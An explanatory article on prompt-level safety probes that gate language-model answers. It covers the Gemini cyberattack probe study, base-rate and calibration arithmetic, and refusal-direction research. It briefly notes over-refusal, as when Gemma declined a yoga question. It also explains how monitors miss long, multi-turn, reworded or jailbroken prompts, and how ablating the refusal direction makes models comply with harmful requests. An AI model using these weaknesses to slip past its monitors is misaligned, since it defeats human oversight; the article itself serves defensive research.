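# Refusing before generation: abstention decisions from classifiers on a language model's internal states

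## What it means to refuse before generating

A large language model is a program that takes a text, the prompt, and continues it a small piece at a time. Developers want these models to decline some requests, such as requests to explain how to make a nerve agent or to summarize a court case that never took place. Most developers train the model itself to write a refusal in such cases. A pre-generation gate instead uses a small classifier, the probe, to turn some of the numbers the model computes while reading the prompt into a score. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses and the model never starts its answer.

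Companies already use probes on prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that screen requests for help with cyberattacks and reports that the work informed the misuse probes now running in Google's public Gemini models.

### From the prompt to the first token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. Each layer then revises the vectors. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector $h$ at one token position changes at layer $\ell$ by addition:

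$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term transforms the vector at that one position. These vectors are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from that distribution.

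*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases in processing a request. In the prefill phase, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. In the decode phase, it generates one token at a time, feeding each new token back through the model to produce the next, until a special token marks the end. Every prompt token passes through every layer before any output appears, so prefill produces one activation vector per layer for each token, or 32,000 vectors for a 1,000-token prompt in a 32-layer model. Because attention carries information forward, the vector at the last prompt token can draw on everything before it.

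The gate acts after the prefill and before decoding, so a refusal saves only the decoding. How much computation that saves depends on the traffic. Agrawal and colleagues tabulate 2024 records from Microsoft's Azure service, in which the median conversational request had 928 prompt tokens and 41 output tokens, and the median coding request had 1,928 and 8. These records are little guide to models that write out long reasoning first, where decoding takes a far larger share of the computation. But a gate that refuses one request in a hundred will not save much computation on any of this traffic, and the main reason to have one is to prevent the answer.

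### The gate and its neighbours

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general definition of a probe. Let $f$ be the original model and $f_\ell(x)$ its activations at layer $\ell$ for an input $x$. A probe is a second classifier $g$ that maps $f_\ell(x)$ to some property $z$, and the engineer trains it on labelled examples while $f$ stays fixed. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

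$$s(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function. The gate is the rule "refuse if $s(x) > \tau$", where $\tau$ is the threshold. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what the layers of a network do, not to decide when a model should refuse.

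*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) points out that probing normally uses the states of all tokens, including the generated ones. Ashok and May instead train their probes on the prompt tokens alone, so a prediction is available before the model generates any output. Only a probe with this restriction can serve as a pre-generation gate.

Belinkov also warns that a successful probe shows only a correlation. The information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. This is a serious limitation for researchers who want to explain the model. It matters less for a gate, which only needs to predict well, but a correlation that plays no part in the model's computation may not hold when the prompts change.

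Four other mechanisms can serve some of the same purposes, and a deployed system may combine several. One is the model's own trained refusal, which is output text and so appears during decoding. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a method by Jain and colleagues that trains the model to begin every refusal with a special token. The operator can then compare that token's probability with a threshold after a single pass over the prompt, which comes close to a gate whose classifier is the model's own last layer. Kramár and colleagues argue that trained refusal needs to be supplemented because current training techniques are not robust enough against people who set out to defeat them.

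A separate text classifier can also screen the prompt and refuse just as early, using the words rather than the activations. The main difference is cost. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a second language model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service, whereas a probe uses activations the main model already computes. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), the probes had 12.6 million parameters, compared with the main model's 8 billion, and ran in under a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. However, anyone can put a text classifier in front of any model, while a probe requires access to the activations and works only with the model whose activations it was trained on.

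The remaining two mechanisms examine the answer. The first is a monitor that checks the text as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such monitor, an exchange classifier built at Anthropic. It first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the output in batches of tokens, together with the prompt. Such a monitor can stop an answer halfway, but the user may have already read the first half. The second mechanism checks the finished answer. It has the most evidence, but either the user must wait for the whole text or the system may have to withdraw something already shown.

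The gate has the least evidence because it must decide before the model has written anything, and some harmful prompts contain little sign of harm. Cunningham and colleagues found that when an attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a harmless text, the attack often becomes detectable only after the model has begun to respond.

### Harm and error

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model should not answer. In safety refusal, answering would be unsafe, even though the model may be able to comply, as in the nerve agent example. In epistemic abstention, the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, for instance because evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise, as with the imaginary court case. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues,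 2024) uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, whatever the reason. The wider usage is convenient for gates because the same mechanism can serve either purpose.

Wen and colleagues also offer a formal scheme that shows what a gate can and cannot measure. They make the decision to abstain depend on three quantities:

- the answerability of the query, $a(x)$;
- the model's confidence in its response, $c(x, y)$;
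- the agreement with human values, either of the query alone, $h(x)$, or of query and response together, $h(x, y)$.

The system abstains if any of these values is zero and answers if all are one. For values in between, the designer chooses how to combine them. Before generation, a gate can estimate $a(x)$ and $h(x)$ directly because both are properties of the prompt. It has to predict confidence in the response $y$ and the harm $y$ would do, because $y$ does not exist yet.

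Unlike a harm label, an error label depends on which model is answering. A larger model may easily answer a question that a small one gets wrong, so the label can change with every upgrade. A harm label depends only on the request and on somebody's view of harm, so it stays the same when the model changes. The system should also respond differently in the two cases. If it expects a wrong answer, it can pass the question to a stronger model or to a person, but passing a request for a nerve agent to a stronger model would make matters worse.

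### What the probe predicts

A probe for safety refusal may predict whether a request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, or whether the model should refuse it. The choice among these targets is easy to overlook because the three labels match on most prompts.

To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collect four kinds of instructions. Two are cases where training has worked: harmful instructions that the model refuses and harmless ones that it accepts. A probe for "is harmful" and a probe for "will refuse" have identical labels on these cases, so no test on them can distinguish the two probes. The other two kinds are harmless instructions that the model refuses and harmful ones that it accepts, for which the two probes have opposite labels.

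A gate is useful for the cases in which the model misbehaves. Suppose a probe predicted with perfect accuracy whether the model will refuse. A gate built on it would refuse exactly the requests that the model was going to refuse anyway, so users would get their refusals sooner and nothing else would change. If an attacker rewords a harmful request so that the model complies, the probe correctly predicts compliance and the gate lets the request through. However, refusal labels are easy to collect automatically. Ashok and May run the model and check whether it answered or abstained, whereas labelling harmfulness requires a person or another model to judge each prompt.

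Whether a model should refuse a prompt also depends on a policy. A security firm may want its internal assistant to write working code that exploits a known software flaw, while the operator of a public chatbot may not. The right decision differs even though the prompt and its potential for harm are the same. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test domain partly because harmful prompts there closely resemble common and valuable requests from people who defend computer systems. Cunningham and colleagues train on labels that depend on a policy. A positive label marks "harmful content requiring refusal", and a written constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons guides the training data. A probe trained on such labels reflects that policy, so when the policy changes, the old labels may be wrong even though the prompts are the same.

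### One gate in numbers

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its policy is to refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. The gate refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

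Prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful, here 0.1%. The miss rate (false negative rate) is the share of harmful requests that the gate lets through, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The over-refusal rate (false positive rate) is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases over-refusal.

Both error rates look respectable, and yet only 900 of the 10,890 refusals are right, about 8%. Eleven of every twelve people whom this gate turns away asked for nothing harmful. With $\pi$ for the prevalence, $m$ for the miss rate and $r$ for the over-refusal rate, the share of refusals that are right is

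$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)r}$$

So many of the gate's refusals are wrong because harmful prompts are rare in the service's real traffic. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the same gate would refuse 450 harmful prompts and 5 harmless ones, so 99% of its refusals would be right. For even half of its refusals to be right in the real traffic, with the miss rate still at 10%, the over-refusal rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. Rates that low are possible in practice, at least for a system that also examines the answer. The one that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Anthropic's production traffic flagged 0.05% of it.

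Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the two groups at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a gate has to run at a single threshold. A probe could give its highest scores to 9,990 of 999,000 harmless requests, perhaps from security professionals, then rank all 1,000 harmful requests above the remaining harmless ones. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but at an over-refusal rate of 1% it would catch none of the harmful requests.

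The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery. The division destroys probability calibration, which means, for example, that about 90% of requests scored 0.9 are harmful. Conversely, a probe that gave every request in the example a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would not rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

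Training on balanced data is a common cause of poor calibration. If a probe learns from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and is well calibrated on that data, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that a request is harmful. In the service's traffic, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If each kind of request looks the same as it did in training, the same score now means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. An operator who read the score as a probability would overestimate the chance of harm by a factor of about a hundred.

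Engineers also use "calibrating" to mean setting a threshold, which is a different operation. They adjust the threshold until the error rate is acceptable on a calibration set, a set of labelled examples not used in training. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar when they set the thresholds of their early classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This method uses only the order of the scores, so it works even if a probe's probabilities are wrong by a factor of a hundred.

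## How a probe on the prompt is built and trained

To build a probe, an engineer collects labelled prompts, runs the model once on each, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, fits a classifier to those vectors and freezes it. Most of these steps are simple enough for one person with a public model. The difficult part is turning the vectors of a long prompt into a single score.

### Labelled prompts and recorded activations

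A probe needs little data because the model has already turned the text into useful features. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, says a few hundred labelled examples are enough and trains on the 450 prompts of XSTest, a public test suite. XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts use the same alarming words as its 250 safe ones, so vocabulary is a poor guide to the label. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes in their Gemini study on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short cyberattack prompts, 1,206 short ordinary ones and 41 multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become malicious in later turns.

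The engineer then runs the model on every prompt without generating an answer and saves the activations, which requires choosing a layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroBreak*, cite earlier findings that safety-relevant meaning often emerges in the middle layers, and Kramár and colleagues use the layer halfway through the model. Tsatsos compares layers to find the best one. He sorts the XSTest prompts into eight groups and sets one aside for testing. For each layer, he fits a simple classifier on six of the remaining seven groups, scores it on the seventh, and repeats this until each of the seven has been used for scoring. He then picks the layer with the best average score. He leaves the test group out of this choice because picking the layer that does best on the test data would make the result look better than it is.

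The best-performing layer varied with the group set aside, ranging from 12 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 for Qwen2.5-14B. Either many layers work about equally well or a few hundred prompts are too few to tell them apart. In both cases, the middle layer is a sensible default.

Most probes use the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer. A probe can instead use the output of a layer's attention or feed-forward part before the model adds it to that sum. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) compared these options on three models in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. On requests about chemical weapons, feed-forward outputs beat the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 points on a version of the AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. On biological topics, the best alternative led by only 1.5 to 3.6 points. Their probes combine all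 layers and score whole conversations, including answers, so the advantage may not carry over to a probe that uses a single layer and only the prompt.

Using all layers also complicates training, because the storage needed for activations grows with the number of layers. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving the activations to disk once so that engineers can quickly try many classifiers on them. Cunningham and colleagues, whose probes use many layers, recompute the activations during training instead to avoid storing them.

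Finally, one must choose which tokens' vectors to give the probe. The simplest choice is the last token, whose vector can draw on the whole prompt. Tsatsos averages the vectors of the last eight tokens. However, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that any single vector holds the earlier context only in compressed and filtered form, and that combining vectors from the whole sequence recovers information that no single position retains.

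### Fitting a classifier to one vector

Suppose first that each prompt has produced one vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. Tsatsos standardises each number by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no number dominates merely because its values are large. Logistic regression is the linear probe from the previous section, applied here to the standardised vector $\tilde h$ and with the squeezing function written out:

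$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \tilde h + b)}}$$

Training consists of finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise a loss over the $N$ labelled prompts, where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log s_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

A harmful prompt with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. The last term penalises large weights. It is needed because a vector from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, each with its own weight. When there are more weights than training prompts, many choices of $w$ can separate the training data perfectly, and the penalty favours one with small weights.

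After fitting the probe, the engineer freezes $w$, $b$, and the means and standard deviations. Scoring a prompt then takes little more than one multiplication per number in the vector.

Most of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested are slightly larger because they first pass each token's activation vector through a small neural network with two layers of width 100. This network is trained together with the rest of the probe. Training ran for 1,000 steps, used all the data in every step, and led to little or no overfitting on the validation data.

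### Combining many tokens

A prompt of $n$ tokens produces $n$ vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, and the gate needs one score. The simplest method gives each token a score $z_j = w \cdot h_j$ and takes the mean:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j$$

For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as averaging the token vectors and scoring the average. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token first because this also shows which words raised the overall score.

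An exponential moving average follows the scores through the prompt and gives recent tokens more weight. The final score is its highest value:

$$E_j = \alpha z_j + (1-\alpha)E_{j-1}, \qquad f_{\text{EMA}} = \max_j E_j$$

Kramár and colleagues took this method from earlier work at Anthropic and use it with $\alpha = 0.5$. They train the probe as an ordinary mean probe and switch to the moving average only when they run the trained probe.

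Attention weighting lets the probe learn which tokens matter. Let $u_j$ be the vector for token $j$ after the small neural network. The probe learns a query vector $q$, which determines how much weight a token gets, and a value vector $v$, which determines what the token contributes:

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \,(v \cdot u_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot u_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot u_k}}$$

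The weights $a_j$ are positive and add up to 1. A probe can have several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and add up their results. Because the query vector is fixed, the program can keep a running weighted average and update it with each token. The computation therefore grows linearly with the length of the text, rather than quadratically as it does for attention inside a language model.

MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the weights and takes the highest value for each of the $H$ heads:

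$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_i \cdot u_j)$$

The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. It averages over every window of $k$ neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. In the Gemini study the windows were 10 tokens long, and attention weights determined how much each token counted within its window. For one head, the score is

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} a_j\,(v \cdot u_j)}{\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} a_j}$$

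*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses a plainer version with unweighted windows of 16 tokens.

### One harmful sentence in a long prompt

A small example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose every ordinary token scores −2, each of the 20 tokens in a harmful sentence scores +6, and the gate refuses when the combined score is above 0. For attention weighting, suppose $q \cdot u_j$ is 5 higher for the harmful tokens, which gives each of them about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. Consider three prompts: a 40-token prompt with the harmful sentence, a 100,000-token prompt with the same sentence, and a harmless 100,000-token prompt in which one token looks exactly like a harmful one to the probe.

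| Method | Short, harmful | Long, harmful | Long, harmless, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention weighting | 5.9 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Hard maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Maximum of unweighted 10-token means | 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.2 |

The mean detects the harmful sentence in the short prompt but not in the long one, where the sentence raises the score only from −2 to −1.9984. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the scores of harmless prompts differ by far more than that.

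Attention weighting fails for a similar reason. The harmful tokens receive over 99% of the weight in the short prompt but about 3% in the long one, where the 99,980 ordinary tokens each have little weight but together outweigh them. A gap of 7.5 instead of 5 would catch the sentence, but training on short prompts does little to widen the gap, because 5 already works almost perfectly on them.

Taking the maximum score over all tokens finds a harmful sentence in a prompt of any length, but it also responds to a single stray token, which is more likely in a long prompt. If one ordinary token in 100,000 scores as harmful by accident, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of triggering the gate. At 100,000 tokens the chance is 63%, and at 900,000 it is 99.99%. An engineer who sets the threshold on short prompts will miss this problem. The moving average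 gives little protection, because with $\alpha = 0.5$ the latest token makes up half of the value.

The unweighted rolling mean classifies all three prompts correctly. Its score would rise above zero only if three stray tokens fell within a window of ten. This can happen in real text because suspicious words cluster, for example in a harmless passage about computer security. The attention weights in the Gemini version can also weaken the protection. If a stray token gets 148 times the weight of its neighbours, its window scores 5.5.

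### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, aiming to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes used only the input, which could include earlier turns of a conversation.

The researchers deliberately made the test sets differ from the training data. For ordinary traffic, they trained on requests from one Google product and tested on coding requests from another. They built the long prompts by adding public code repositories to a short request until the prompt was close to Gemini's length limit. The harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the attack versions, the researchers put the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Except in one comparison, they trained the probes without long prompts. They also set the thresholds using only short prompts.

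For comparison, the researchers prompted three Gemini models to classify the same inputs. The table shows some of the results. The weighted error in the last column combines all nine test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

| Classifier | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
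|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe with long training prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 2.53% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
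| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 3.71% |
| Mean linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe with moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 38.14% |

The results follow the pattern of the small example. All the probes miss between 8% and 16% of short attacks, so testing only on those would give little reason to prefer one probe over another. On long attacks, the mean linear probe misses 99.13% and the plain attention probe misses 87.88%. The MultiMax probe with 20 heads misses none, but it flags 82.14% of harmless long prompts, which makes it useless as a gate. Another MultiMax probe flags only 7.76% of them. Each head adds its own maximum to the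 total, so more heads probably give stray tokens more chances to raise it.

Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe for their further experiments. It misses 3.03% of the long attacks and flags 1.23% of the harmless long prompts. The miss rate reflects at most about 13 misses, because only 436 long attack prompts remained after the researchers removed attacks that overlapped with the training data.

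The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear probes. In a separate test on Gemma-2 9B, a smaller public model, Kramár and colleagues found that their training setup gave linear probes a median AUROC of 0.81, whereas ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.95. They attribute the gap to settings tuned for larger probes. Better settings might have reduced the linear probe's misses on short attacks, but could hardly have made a mean over 900,000 tokens work well. The same test also shows that the more elaborate methods are unnecessary when the training and test data are alike, since the plain attention probe reached 0.983, slightly ahead of the rolling one at 0.979.

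### Probes against prompted models

In the Gemini study's main table, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than every probe, although the text says that one of the probes outperforms all the language models. The ranking depends on the weights, and two rolling probes came first under an earlier weighting that counted misses less. A fairer summary is that the best probes come close to the two larger models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, and do better than the smaller Flash Lite.

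The selected probe and prompted Flash also make different mistakes. Each misses 8.58% of the short attacks. The probe misses half as many long attacks as Flash and flags fewer harmless security questions that resemble attacks (6.71% against 14.09%). But it misses about twice as many multi-turn attacks and more of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories (42.46% against 20.65%). Such differences are one reason to combine the two, as the study also did.

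He and colleagues tested the rolling probe as a baseline and argue that, like any method based on a maximum or on sharply peaked attention weights, it relies too much on a few high-scoring tokens and so raises false alarms when experts use technical terms. Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens. On chemical-weapons requests to Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 81.0, against 70.1 for the rolling probe, on the measure that emphasises low false positive rates. Neighbouring windows overlap, so one extreme token can still raise eight of them at once, which limits the protection. He and colleagues report that performance still falls in professional conversations full of technical terms. Their method was designed to monitor conversations of about 3,000 tokens during generation, so its behaviour on a million-token prompt is unknown.

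### Training cost, random seeds and error bars

Training on long prompts can avoid the problem. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained this way missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, so the architecture can handle such attacks if the training data include them. But training took 22 times the resources, because the activations no longer fit into the processors' memory. With 4,096 numbers per token at two bytes each, a million-token prompt would take up about 8 gigabytes. The rolling probe achieved a similar error when trained only on short prompts.

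The AlphaEvolve probe in the table was designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at MultiMax-like solutions on its own. It used some long prompts as feedback, so the probe's good performance on long prompts is weaker evidence of generalisation than the rolling probe's.

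A probe's results also depend on chance, because training starts from random weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. Compared with the median seed, this reduced the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average and by 0.3 points for the median design. The choice of design matters far more, since moving from the mean linear probe to the best design reduced the error by nearly four points.

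The seed chosen using the validation data was often not the best one. For the plain attention probe, the chosen seed had an error of 3.5%, while the best of the 100 seeds had an error of 1.8%, lower than that of any classifier in the table. A likely reason is that the validation data contained only short prompts, so it could not be used to tell which seeds would work well on long ones.

The error bars are wide, and those of most leading methods overlap. When the researchers simulated repeating the whole selection, the rolling probe beat the AlphaEvolve probe in 51% of cases, about what chance would produce, but it beat the linear probes in every simulated comparison. The error bars for probes reflect variation across random seeds, while those for language models reflect the limited number of test prompts. Since the probes' results are also subject to that second uncertainty, their error bars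 are, if anything, too narrow.

Google takes precautions against cyberattacks because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro reached an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks, though not the critical level (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). Kramár and colleagues do not say which probe design Google now runs in its public models, and they measured their error rates on test sets rather than live traffic.

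## What probes for harmful requests detect

The Gemini probes were trained on prompts labeled as either cyberattacks or ordinary requests. A probe can learn any feature that correlates with these labels, so a high score may mean that the request is harmful, that it only sounds harmful, or that the model is about to refuse it.

| Prompt | Harmful? | Sounds harmful? | Model refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
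| "How can I kill a person?", refused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A question about baking a cake, answered | No | No | No |
| "How can I kill a Python process?", answered | No | Yes | No |
| The same Python question, wrongly refused | No | Yes | Yes |
| A harmful request in innocent wording, answered | Yes | No | No |

Only prompts like the last three can show which feature a probe has learned, and they are rarer and harder to collect.

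### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Before a chat model processes a request, the software wraps it in a template, whose last few tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied the activations at these closing tokens in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For every layer $\ell$ and closing token $i$, they subtracted the mean harmless activation $\nu$ from the mean harmful activation $\mu$:

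$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \mu_i^{(\ell)} - \nu_i^{(\ell)}$$

From these candidates they picked the vector that gave the most control over refusal. With $\hat r$ for that vector rescaled to length one, they removed its component from every activation $h$:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Removing the vector made the models comply with many harmful requests they would normally have refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

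This vector became known as the refusal direction, although the calculation uses harmful and harmless prompts rather than refused and accepted ones. The models refused nearly all of the harmful prompts and accepted nearly all of the harmless ones, so researchers could not use this data to separate harmfulness from refusal. Later work often used the direction to predict harmfulness.

Zhao and colleagues had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the closing template tokens are missing. This suggested that the refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the request. They therefore compared the model's internal states at the last token of the request and the last token of the template, using the four kinds of instructions described earlier. At each position they made one cluster from refused harmful prompts and another from accepted harmless ones, then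 checked which cluster the accepted harmful prompts and the refused harmless prompts were closer to.

Zhao and colleagues found that harmful prompts that the model accepted lay closer to the other harmful prompts at the last token of the request, but closer to the accepted harmless ones at the last token of the template. Harmless prompts that the model refused lay closer to the other harmless prompts at the last token of the request, but closer to the refused harmful ones at the last token of the template. In Llama 2, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts at the request is also nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of about 0.1 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction).

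Adding either direction to the activations can make a model refuse, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, it answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The unchanged answer is weak evidence, since a direction with no effect at all would give the same result. A request about making a bomb gives stronger evidence. The model normally answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", so the model denied that the request could cause harm. The refusal direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal whatever the question is, rather than towards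 judging that something is harmful.

The choice of token therefore matters for a gate. In a chat model, the last input token, which is the natural default, belongs to the template, where activations track whether the model is about to refuse. Ordinary tests do not reveal the problem. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes at the last token of the request and the last token of the template in eight chat models, and all of them reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. The two positions gave different results only after further training had weakened the models' refusals. The unchanged probes then missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the template's last token and at most 3% at the request's. The distinction may matter less in future models, since *HARC* (2026) describes a training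 method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions.

### Why copying the refusal adds little

A gate that perfectly copies the model's refusals prevents no harm, and an imperfect gate can fail in the same way. A harmful request gets an answer only if the gate lets it through and the model then complies:

$$P(\text{answered} \mid \text{harmful}) = P(\text{complies} \mid \text{harmful}) \times P(\text{passes} \mid \text{harmful, complies})$$

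Here "complies" means that the model would comply if the gate let the request through. Suppose the model complies with 5% of harmful requests. One gate catches 95% of harmful requests, but these are exactly the ones the model would refuse anyway. It misses every request the model would comply with, so the last factor is 1 and 5% of harmful requests still get an answer. A second gate catches only 80% of harmful requests, but it also catches 80% of those the model would comply with, so only 1% get an answer. The second gate prevents more harmful answers even though its overall miss rate is four times as high.

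The relevant figure is therefore the miss rate on harmful requests that the model accepts. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence with Latent Guard, a detector that assigns a prompt to the nearer of the two clusters at the last token of the request. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the harmful prompts that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. Latent Guard still missed a quarter of these prompts, and the harmfulness signal stayed strong for only some kinds of jailbreak (prompts that defeat a model's safety training).

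Latent Guard can also recognise harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. A gate can only add refusals, so the operator would need another mechanism to make the model answer these prompts.

### Trigger words and phrasing

A probe that does not copy refusals may still respond only to the wording of a request. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that many published probes do this. They trained classifiers on the last token's activations in the final layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The malicious prompts came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but the same classifiers detected only between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts in two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

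To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences. It exceeded 95% accuracy on most pairs of datasets. These counts are therefore enough to tell most of the pairs apart, but the probes may use other clues, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

In a more direct experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt but kept its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts without changing their meaning, the share flagged by a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on AdvBench fell from 79% to 4%. Individual words also triggered false positives, with the probes flagging 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

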